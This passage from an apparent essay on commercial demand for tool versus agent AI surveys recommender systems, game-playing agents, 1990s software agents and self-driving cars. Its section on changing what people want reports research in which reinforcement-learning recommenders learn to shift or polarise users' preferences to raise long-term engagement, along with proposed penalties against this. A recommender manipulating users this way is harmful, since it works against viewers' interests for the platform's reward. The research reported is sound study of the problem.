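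But nobody approves what appears on the screen. Meta (2026) told investors in July that 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps each day. If each person saw 100 posts a day, and an employee spent one second approving each post, the work would take 100 million hours a day, or 12.5 million full-time employees. A bad suggestion usually wastes only a moment of the viewer's time and loses the platform almost no money, so under the break-even model the platform has no reason to pay for approval.

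A recommender therefore acts alone in choosing what to offer and only advises on what to watch. Some designs also take over much of the choice of what to watch. With autoplay, the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. In a feed of short videos, such as YouTube Shorts or Instagram Reels, a video is already playing when it appears, and the viewer can only swipe it away. On the scale of execution authority, these systems act unless somebody objects. Beaupré attributed the success of swipeable feeds to viewers feeling overwhelmed by choice, and said the format "eases the burden of decisionmaking". He gave no figures, but if he is right, many viewers wanted fewer decisions rather than better advice.

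### How a platform builds a feed

When somebody opens YouTube, several programs called candidate generators each pick a small set of videos from the millions available. A separate model predicts how the viewer would respond to each candidate and ranks the videos accordingly. In a talk transcribed by AI Engineer, a speaker from YouTube said the data behind these predictions include the last hundred videos the viewer watched, how deeply the viewer engaged with them, and the viewer's comments, subscriptions, age and location.

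The platform logs what it showed and what the viewer did, then retrains its models on the logs, so what it shows now determines what data its models can learn from later. A video that nobody sees gets no clicks, even if people would have liked it.

### From predicted ratings to return visits

Early recommenders predicted ratings. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its subscribers' star ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system. Subscribers who liked their films were more likely to keep paying. But ratings were scarce. The contest data held about 100 million ratings, covering only about 1 percent of the possible pairs of subscriber and film.

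Clicks and viewing times are far more plentiful, because people produce them just by using the service. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) call learning from such data an important step in improving recommenders. Clicks also suited services funded by advertising, since each click opened another page that could carry an advertisement.

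However, ranking by clicks favours misleading titles and pictures, and in 2012 YouTube began giving more weight to watch time. The invented example below shows how much the objective matters. It assumes that a visit tomorrow would last 40 minutes.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes today | Increase in the chance of a visit tomorrow | Expected minutes over both days |
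|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
| B | 4% | 10 | 0.4 | None | 0.4 |
| C | 3% | 10 | 0.3 | 1 percentage point | 0.7 |

A platform that ranks by clicks would put A first. One that ranks by today's watch time would favour B, and one that counts whether the user returns tomorrow would favour C.

Watch time is also a flawed measure, because, as Beaupré described, a viewer may stay with a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube had another reason to care about what people were watching in 2017, when several large companies suspended their spending after their advertisements ran beside extremist videos. Fortune's unnamed sources described two newer measures, total time on the site and "quality watch time".

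Return visits are harder to work with. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a 2022 paper listed on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page, explains that they are sparse and give a weak signal compared with the noise. A single video rarely decides whether somebody opens the app next week. Even so, by 2026 Beaupré described YouTube's objective as long-term value to the user, measured by whether people come back. He said that no single metric was enough and that the weights varied between people, devices and moments. Return visits matter commercially because a viewer who returns for years sees far more advertising than one who spends a single long evening on the site.

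### Reinforcement learning at YouTube and Facebook

To optimize for what happens hours later, a platform has to credit each recommendation with its later effects. Chen and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning in one of YouTube's candidate generators. The program uses a viewer's history to set the probability of recommending each available video. Training adds up the reward, based on measures such as watch time, that the logs show in the 4 to 10 hours after each recommendation, then raises that video's probability in proportion to the total. Videos that the viewer did not click get no reward.

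The logs came from older recommenders, which biases what a new one learns from them. In one of the paper's simulations, ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old recommender showed the worst item most often and the best item least often. A new recommender trained directly on those logs would choose the best item only 4.5 percent of the time, as often as the worst, because the best item's rarity in the logs cancels out its high reward. The correction weights each example by the new recommender's probability of choosing the item divided by the old one's. With this weighting, the new recommender learns to choose the best item.

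YouTube shows a page of videos rather than one, so Chen and colleagues added another correction that stops promoting a video once it is likely to appear somewhere on the page. This leaves room for other good videos. If the program fills a page with 16 random draws, the correction multiplies the training step by about 14 for a video with a 1 percent chance per draw, and by less than 0.1 for one with a 30 percent chance.

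In a live test, this page-level correction increased watch time by 0.85 percent, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 percent. If YouTube's total watch time was the billion hours a day it reported in 2017, that increase would be 8.5 million hours a day. The test doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning itself, because the version used for comparison also used it. Adding some randomness to the recommendations, so that the logs covered more videos, raised watch time by 0.07 percent. Correcting for the old recommenders' choices made no significant difference to watch time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53 percent. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more, though people also skip from video to video when they are bored.

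*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook applied reinforcement learning to notifications. Facebook's older system predicted whether a person would click on a notification and whether it would lead to "meaningful interactions". These predictions missed effects that appeared much later and did not measure how much the notification added to what the person would have done anyway. The new system estimates the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it only if sending is better by a large enough margin. The system receives a reward for activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification, which keeps the volume down.

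At first the new program did no better than the old one, but it soon pulled ahead as Facebook retrained it each day on the results of its own choices. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity but give no figure. Sending a notification is also closer to taking an action than ranking a feed is, because a notification reaches people who have not opened the app.

### Ranking with language models

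Since then, language models have become part of ranking. AI Engineer describes a 2025 talk on how YouTube adapted Gemini, Google's language model, into a general recommender. YouTube then derived smaller models from it to select and rank candidate videos. Meta runs every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels through a language model that analyses features such as topic and tone, and its ranking systems can use the results. Meta's engineers also use language-model agents to judge the quality of content, spot trends and test changes to the ranking.

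Platforms still judge these changes mainly by how much people use the service. Meta said that its largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent. The previous autumn, Meta (2025) had credited its recommendations with increasing time spent on Facebook by 5 percent and on Threads by 10 percent in one quarter. *S²GR* (2026) reports that its new recommender increased both time in the app and the frequency of viewing in a seven-day trial on a large short-video platform. The trial compared it with another recommender, giving each to 5.25 percent of the platform's users.

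Researchers are still extending the approach YouTube used in 2018. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies it to whole sessions and corrects for a series of past choices rather than one. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a system that makes personalised videos as well as recommending them. The system increased advertising revenue in live tests, although videos still take too long to generate on the spot. Its task is broader than choosing among videos other people have made.

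### Changing what people want

Optimising over a longer period makes a recommender more like an agent because it can reward the system for changing what the viewer likes. Suppose someone watches ten minutes of cooking videos a day. If the system shows political videos instead, today's viewing falls to five minutes, but there is a 20 percent chance that the person becomes a political enthusiast who watches 30 minutes a day from then on. A system that maximises today's minutes would keep showing cooking. One that also counts the next 29 days would show politics, because the expected gain over those days is 116 minutes (0.2 × 20 × 29), compared with a loss of five minutes today.

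A recommender that changes a user's interests without being asked to is goal-directed, but the change serves the objective that the platform set rather than a goal of the system's own. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that policies which exploit changing preferences "are bound to arise" as platforms pursue long-term engagement. It gives the example of a shop whose recommender learns to shift customers' tastes to increase sales, at the customers' expense, without anybody intending it.

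In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a program learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because polarised users were easier to please later. One proposed remedy is to record what users like at the start and reward the system for the engagement that this record predicts, so that it gains nothing by changing them. The paper's objection is that people also change by themselves, so somebody who developed an interest in politics would keep getting recommendations based on an outdated record. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting how a recommender would change its users before deploying it, and penalising changes outside a range that the designers consider safe. This relies on the designers' judgement, but in simulations it avoided manipulation while still keeping users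 engaged.

Field experiments have tested more broadly whether ranked feeds change people's opinions at all. Before the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In a 2023 experiment on X, people who moved from a chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks became more conservative on some issues, while moving people the other way had no comparable effect.

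The X result suggests that a ranked feed can shift opinions, but not that the system had learned to shift them to increase its reward. Ranking posts by predicted clicks could have the same effect by accident. To distinguish between these explanations, a platform could randomly assign users to recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they count rewards, then compare how the users' interests change. YouTube's 2018 system counted rewards over a window of 4 to 10 hours, so it would have received little reward for changes that took weeks to produce results.

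### A predictor or an optimiser

Gwern cites YouTube's move from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning as a case of an agent replacing a tool. On this view, platforms paid for systems that optimised over longer and longer periods. Someone who thinks commercial demand has favoured tools could reply that the platforms were paying for better predictions, and that viewers still decide what to watch.

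The defender's account explains much of this. Clicks and minutes were poor measures of what viewers liked, so each change of objective may simply have improved the advice. Beaupré says that YouTube recommends longer videos because people who watch on television want them, though PPC Land points out that outsiders cannot separate this demand from YouTube's design decisions. The 2018 program was also only one of many candidate generators, and a separate model still ranked its candidates, so Gwern's example overstates how much of the recommender YouTube replaced.

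But platforms judge their recommenders by sessions, time spent and advertising revenue, and better advice does not explain why they use those measures. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said its revenue was driven mainly by how engaging its services are and how well it makes money from that engagement. Advertising supplied $59.4 billion of the company's $60.8 billion in revenue that quarter. The optimiser account fits this commercial demand better, because the platform sets the objective and most viewers pay nothing. Karnofsky's navigation app serves the goal of the person it advises, whereas a recommender advises the viewer in pursuit of the platform's goal. Premise 1 of the market claim, that buyers want systems they can direct, holds for the platform, but meeting that demand does not give the viewer any control.

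### What viewers and governments can change

Platforms have also given viewers some control. Instagram users can use a page called "Your Algo" to describe in ordinary language what they want to see, and Facebook has a similar feature called "Shape Your Feed". These users direct the system without approving each choice. Meta reports that over 80 percent of the people who engage with the Facebook feature keep using it, but doesn't report how many people that is. YouTube has long offered a feed containing only the channels a viewer subscribes to. Yet Beaupré said that people watch more videos from those channels through the suggestions listed beside the video they are watching than through this feed. This may be because they prefer the recommender's choices, or just because of where YouTube puts the list.

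Governments have pushed harder for feeds without personalisation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit by American states that accused it of designing features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the terms include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, which only a parent can lift, and the option of a feed without personalisation. Meta must also block notifications to these users at night and during school hours by default. A federal judge signed the agreement the same day, PPC Land (2026) reports.

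The daily limit will drop to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to do so, saying the protections would be truly effective only if those platforms joined. Meta also has a commercial reason to want this, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can otherwise switch to a rival's feed.

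## Game-playing agents: built without customers

YouTube and Facebook adopted reinforcement learning to increase viewing and visits, which earned them money. But the laboratories best known for reinforcement learning in the 2010s had hardly any customers for what they made with it. DeepMind trained programs to play Atari video games, Go and StarCraft II, and OpenAI trained one to play Dota 2. These were the most agent-like AI systems of the decade, and premise 3 of the market claim, that developers build what buyers pay for, does not explain why the laboratories made them.

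### How a program learned to play Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team and acted about seven times a second, or some 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares this with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. The program chose from at least 8,000 possible actions each time, and it could see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

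The program was a neural network that took in the game so far and gave each possible action a probability. It learned by playing against itself, and a fifth of its games were against older versions. Training made actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less. Rewarding only wins would have given little indication of which of the 20,000 actions had helped, so OpenAI also rewarded intermediate results, such as collecting resources, and subtracted whatever the other team earned.

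About every two seconds during training, OpenAI Five learned from some 2 million steps, as many as in 100 full games, which would take a person 75 hours to play. Training ran for 180 days over ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second.) In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, or 99 percent if the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned are excluded.

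### Why the skill stayed in the game

OpenAI could run thousands of games of Dota 2 at once, losing one wasted only computing time, and each game ended in a clear result. A firm that wanted an agent to negotiate with its suppliers could not let it practise on thousands of real negotiations at once, and nobody could easily write down a score that weighed this month's price against a supplier's goodwill next year. Google's data-centre cooling was much closer to a game, with sensors to read, a few settings to change and energy use as the score.

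Engineers had to adapt the trained network whenever OpenAI extended the program or the game's publisher released a new version, even if the rules changed only slightly. They performed this "surgery", as they called it, more than 20 times because retraining from scratch would have cost too much. The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and it relied on hand-written rules to decide which items to buy. On the scales of autonomy, OpenAI Five made a long chain of connected decisions on its own, but only in one domain.

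Even game companies had little reason to buy game-playing agents. Few players would enjoy an opponent that beats them 99 times in 100, and companies could already make beatable opponents with conventional programming.

### Alphabet's money

Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wanted to build general-purpose intelligence that could solve many kinds of problem, according to Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020). Games were a way to make progress towards that goal. DeepMind's accounts show that Google helped fund the company by waiving a $1.5 billion loan.

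| Year | DeepMind's revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | £302 million loss |
| 2018 | £103 million | £470 million loss |
| 2019 | £266 million | £477 million loss |
| 2020 | £826 million | First profit |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £113 million profit |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | £174 million profit |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion from 2017 to 2019, three times what Google had paid for it. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind takes on billion dollar debt and loses $572 million* reports staff costs of £398 million in 2018. In 2019 Google waived a £1.1 billion loan to the company.

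The later profits do not mean that DeepMind had found customers. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* notes that DeepMind sold nothing directly to consumers and had announced no deals with outside companies. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, all its revenue that year came from research it did for other companies in the Alphabet group, and Google had promised in writing to keep supporting it. Alphabet was on both sides of these transactions, so the revenue reflects how much Alphabet was willing to spend on AI research, not how much outside customers would have paid for DeepMind's work.

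Google was more like an investor than a buyer, although someone defending premise 3 could count it as the customer. It did get practical benefits, including lower cooling costs and more accurate travel times in Google Maps, but it had no use for a StarCraft player as such. It was paying for the researchers and what they might build later.

### OpenAI's donors and Microsoft's discount

OpenAI began as a non-profit. Its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015), named donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, who had together committed $1 billion. It described OpenAI's research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

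Computing was a large expense, and cloud companies supplied it cheaply for their own business reasons. Microsoft's discount to OpenAI was mostly a marketing expense. According to emails and slides from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reviewed by GeekWire, in 2016 Microsoft wanted to win OpenAI from Amazon, gain a "halo effect" for its cloud service, Azure, and attract developers. It sold OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million and expected to lose $15 million on the deal, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*.

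In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for computing with a list price of about $300 million for the Dota project. Microsoft's executives calculated that the deal would lose the company about $150 million. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes the head of Azure, Jason Zander, as saying that the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million in extra revenue. Altman also offered to share OpenAI's technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in return for $35–50 million of computing. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to pay for that much. That is about the closest anyone came to putting a commercial price on a game-playing agent. Microsoft turned the project down, and OpenAI ran it on Google's cloud.

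Microsoft's marketing staff also did not want to promote "machines beating humans", and its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, suggested that OpenAI work on extending human abilities instead. The market claim predicts a similar preference for tools, but Microsoft was worried about its image and had not asked customers what they would buy.

### A vehicle and a pilot's assistant

Governments had also paid for agents before there was a market. In 1983 DARPA, the American defence research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. One project was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot that the contractor Martin Marietta built to drive itself. In 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre at 3 km an hour. Another project, the Pilot's Associate, was a group of expert systems meant to monitor a fighter aircraft's equipment, assess threats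 and propose tactics.

DARPA chose these projects partly because they would force researchers to improve computer vision, reasoning and hardware. Neither system entered service. Military funding produced an early agent without commercial demand, but the agent did not work well enough to use. DARPA also funded something much closer to tool AI where a trained pilot was already in the cockpit, so projects without commercial customers did not always produce agents.

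### The turn to text

Premise 3 became more accurate as AI research became more expensive. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing. It did not want to build a product, because "that would mean changing our focus", and planned to license its technology instead. Microsoft's reasons had changed too. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had found OpenAI's work on language models more promising than other approaches. Scott had also become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was.

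Eleven months later, OpenAI did launch a product, which gave developers access to its GPT-3 language models through what OpenAI (2020) called a "text in, text out" interface. The company described commercial products as a way to secure enough funding. When it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September, OpenAI reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications for access. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and reached 100 million users within two months. In February 2023 OpenAI began selling a subscription for $20 a month. These early products wrote text, and any further action was up to the people using them.

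Meanwhile, OpenAI closed its robotics programme in October 2020 (*Bye Bye Bots*). The team had trained a mechanical hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on the programme, said that a lack of data was holding robotics back while other fields had plenty (VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*). He also said that the team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning on data that its robots generated themselves, but that some components were missing (quoted in Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*).

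Andrej Karpathy worked on an earlier OpenAI project that tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the project was "way too early" and that the field's years of reinforcement learning on games had been "a misstep". An untrained program clicking around a website almost never completes a task, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from.

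Suppose a task takes ten correct steps in a row. A program that chooses at random and gets each step right one time in 20 will succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts. A language model that can already interpret the words on the page might get each step right 80 percent of the time and succeed about once in nine attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. Karpathy concluded that developers had to train the language model first and then build the agent on top of it.

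The success of text prediction is the strongest evidence that the market once favoured tools. OpenAI had worked on both tools and agents, and the systems that produced text for people to use found a mass market. But customers could not have chosen a general-purpose agent instead, because nobody had a working one to sell. Zaremba and Karpathy attributed the agents' failures to missing data and sparse rewards, not to a lack of interest from buyers. As late as October 2025, Karpathy said employers did not use agents in place of staff because "they just don't work".

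OpenAI's rules also favoured tools. In 2020 it reviewed each application before launch, asked how open-ended the application was, and listed keeping a human in the loop as one way to make it safer. Developers therefore could not freely launch more autonomous products. The early market shows that people would pay for tools, but it is weak evidence of whether they preferred tools to agents. Customers' choices once language-model agents worked are much better evidence.

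### Reinforcement learning comes back

A language model that only predicts text is awkward to use. If someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI addressed this in 2022 with InstructGPT, which it trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings. Its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning, much as resources and victories had in Dota, and OpenAI used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

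From 2024, developers also used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The same approach works for longer tasks. A coding agent can read files, edit them and run commands for an hour, then earn a reward if the finished program passes its tests. The tests play the same role as the game score did for OpenAI Five, and developers can run many copies of the task at once.

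These checkable tasks are also commercially attractive. Karpathy said in April 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026) that fields such as programming suit reinforcement learning because a test either passes or fails, and that they are also worth more to business customers, so laboratories put most of their staff on them. Premise 3 holds fairly well here, but it favours agents, because developers can train agents to do the work that businesses value.

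### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Besides the economic case for agents, Gwern argues that systems that act learn better than systems that only predict, because they can choose their own data and look for the examples they would learn most from. Suppose a material fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees. A program that chooses each test can start at 512 degrees, halve the range every time, and find the limit to within one degree in ten tests. A program that must learn from tests at random temperatures would need a thousand or more.

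AlphaGo is Gwern's main example from games. It reached roughly professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became better than any human by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those records. Gwern adds that records of expert behaviour leave out the situations that experts know how to avoid, so a system trained only on such records may fail badly in those situations.

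The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied in 2023 that AI systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict static data. He accepted that agents would be useful and that people would build them, and he did not claim that tools could deliver the same economic benefits. But he argued that intelligence and agency are separable. Training a large model takes trillions of small adjustments, far too many to make by having it act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that about 99.9 percent of the computing behind GPT-3.5 had gone into text prediction, with a small amount of further training to turn the predictor into a chatbot. He thought an agent built on such a model would also get most of its intelligence from text prediction.

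OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT largely support him. Training GPT-3 to predict text took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, while the later training of the largest InstructGPT model took about 65, less than 2 percent of the total. Reinforcement learning for OpenAI Five, which could only play Dota, had taken more than ten times as much compute as InstructGPT's later training. Gwern partly anticipated this result in his essay, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

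But the share of computing is a poor measure of how much each stage of training contributes. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a reasoning model it had made from one of its language models using reinforcement learning alone. The reinforcement learning took about 4 percent as much computing time as training the original model, but raised the share of problems the model solved in a difficult mathematics competition from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. Barak's estimate also no longer describes every leading model. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as its pretraining, the initial training to predict text.

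Gwern was right that a system can become more capable by learning from the results of its own actions. As Barak argued, though, prediction has to come first, at least for general-purpose systems so far. Gwern's broader claim is harder to assess because the essay counts many things as actions, including selecting which parts of a network's input to use. The text predictors Barak describes also do this, even though no one has given them permission to act in the world.

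A system trained through real attempts at a task need not be an agent once it is finished. Someone who asks R1-Zero a mathematics question, for example, gets an answer and decides what to do with it. Gwern's argument about learning gives developers a strong reason to let systems act during training. Whether customers let them act afterwards still depends on how much work it takes to approve their actions and how much harm their mistakes do.

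## Software assistants and self-driving cars: autonomy wanted before it worked

Companies that built software agents in the 1990s and self-driving cars in the 2010s meant to sell them from the start, unlike OpenAI, which trained its Dota 2 agent without a customer in mind. For years neither product worked well enough, so low sales in those years are weak evidence that people did not want them.

### Agents to read the mail and do the shopping

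Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Laboratory, thought people would soon have too much to do on their computers to start every task with a click. She wanted them to delegate to software agents that could "operate autonomously to fulfill a set of tasks", as quoted in MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*. Her group's mail agent, Maxims, learned to suggest what to do with new messages from how its user had handled earlier ones. In a 1994 paper, Maes described two confidence thresholds that the user could set. The agent made a suggestion when its confidence passed the lower threshold and acted without asking when it passed the higher one. Kozierok, also at the Media Laboratory, built a scheduling agent that let users delegate more as they came to trust it.

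General Magic, which began as a project at Apple, tried to sell agents to the public. Its Telescript language let the owner of a handheld computer send a small program across a network to do a job on a distant machine. In its launch announcement, *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994), the company promised agents for tasks ranging from sorting mail to shopping. AT&T opened PersonaLink, a network for these agents, that September.

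Few people signed up. Motorola's handheld cost $1,500, and sending data over its slow, patchy radio network could cost $400 or more a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*. In April 1996, PersonaLink was still the only commercial service using Telescript, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996), so a shopping agent had few services to use. Shops were opening on the web instead. AT&T (1996) closed PersonaLink that August as part of its move to the internet, and General Magic (1996) reported accumulated losses of $104.8 million in its third-quarter results.

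Shopping agents on the web did better, but they only gave advice. Jango, which grew out of research at the University of Washington, searched dozens of sites at once and reported what it found (University of Washington, *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping*, 1997). The customer then chose a shop and bought the product there. Tweney reported that the search company Excite acquired Jango's maker that October.

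Automatic buying would probably have gone badly. *The Impact of Shopbots on Electronic Markets* (Smith, 2002) reviews a study of nearly 40,000 book searches in which only 49 percent of customers chose the cheapest offer. Many paid more to use a shop they knew, partly because a table of prices could not show which shops were reliable. An agent that always bought the cheapest copy would have gone against its owner's preference about half the time. Some sellers of computer parts also advertised very cheap memory with a high failure rate, hoping to draw visitors to their sites and sell them something better. A simple agent would have bought the faulty memory. By 2001 most shopping agents also let shops pay for a higher place in the results, which gave customers another reason to check them.

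### Shneiderman, Maes and the broken car

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from a 1997 debate on the future of software between Maes and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which people point at things on the screen, see the results at once and can undo them. One of his displays plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials took to decide on their treatment. Odd lines of dots turned out to be groups arrested together in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person would notice in such a display.

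His main concern was that people should take responsibility for what they did with a system, so he wanted them to feel in control of it. He said that pilots and nuclear plant operators tend to switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do. He also thought users wanted to feel that they had done the job themselves.

Maes replied that there were jobs people did not want to do. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, "I still wouldn't fix it." She would tell a mechanic what she wanted done and give up control over the details, as long as the result was good enough and saved her time. She thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right, so she had chosen to work on tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting web pages. Her reasoning is close to that of the break-even model. She also agreed with Shneiderman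 that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it.

Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague used it to photograph the debate, and most of the pictures were blurred because he didn't know which part of the scene the camera focused on. Shneiderman took this as a warning that agents don't always do what people expect. But autofocus cameras sold very well, presumably because most buyers preferred an occasional blurred picture to focusing every shot by hand.

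Shneiderman accepted automation that worked out of sight, like the controls that adjust a car's engine when the driver presses the pedal. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed combining the two approaches. His program Lookout read a user's email and estimated the likelihood that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, offered to help, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

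### Preference, capability and missing infrastructure

Neither side in the debate could show what customers would do with a reliable general assistant, because nobody sold one. Shneiderman cited commercial failures such as Microsoft Bob, which used cartoon characters to guide people around their computers. Bob's failure is evidence against cartoon guides, and Maes agreed that the most successful agents were nearly invisible.

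The book buyers who passed over the cheapest offer preferred certain shops, and an agent that knew their preferences could have followed them. Shopping agents therefore failed to go further partly because they weren't capable enough. General Magic's network was expensive and nearly empty, so customers never had the chance to turn down a useful agent. There is also little evidence that they would have paid for one, since the company's money came mainly from investors and corporate partners.

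Narrow delegation did succeed in the 1990s. On eBay, which opened in 1995, a bidder can set a maximum price, and the software raises their bid in small steps as others compete. Maes's group built a similar system for sellers, called Kasbah. The owner of a CD could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months. Kasbah was an experiment at one university, but eBay ran a whole market. Its software could place bids directly, and the buyer's limit capped the cost of a mistake. Millions of people let the software bid for them, though few would have called it an agent.

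### From the desert to paid rides

DARPA, which had funded the Autonomous Land Vehicle in the 1980s, returned to driverless vehicles with a series of races. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose robot crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, but the best of the 15 starters covered just over seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, six completed a race through mock city streets that had traffic but no pedestrians.

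Google hired engineers from the winning teams in 2009 and spent $1.1 billion on self-driving cars by the end of 2015. Its project became Waymo, now owned by Alphabet. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise, while Ford and Volkswagen pledged about $3.6 billion to Argo AI. Estimates of spending across the industry range from $16 billion by 2019, for 30 leading companies, to about $100 billion by 2022. Hardly any of this money came from passengers, so it reflects what investors expected people to buy. They had good reason to expect demand, since people already spent so much on taxis.

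The main setbacks for self-driving cars came from crashes and doubts about when the cars would be profitable, and had little to do with a shortage of willing passengers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the test driver was watching a video on her phone. Ford closed Argo in 2022 because it thought profitable driverless cars were still far off, and switched to driver assistance. In 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in 2024.

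Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, and by October it operated in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). California's regulator counted 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50 percent more than a year earlier. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

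Many customers waited for access. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people from Waymo's interest list rode before the service opened to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Some also paid extra. In San Francisco in spring 2025, the average Waymo ride cost about $20, compared with about $15 for Uber and Lyft, according to one price comparison. Some Waymo riders may have been paying for the novelty.

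It is less clear whether fares can cover the full cost. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though these figures include other businesses and the cost of expansion. Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles that quarter without a passenger. The rides show strong demand at prices investors still subsidise.

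### Why partial automation sold first

Meanwhile, most buyers could get only driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road. It can sell long before the software can drive safely on its own, because the driver catches most of its mistakes. Suppose that once every 1,000 miles a system makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and an attentive driver catches 499 of every 500. The car then crashes once every 500,000 miles, roughly as often as American drivers have crashes that are reported to the police. Without a driver, someone travelling 10,000 miles a year would crash ten times.

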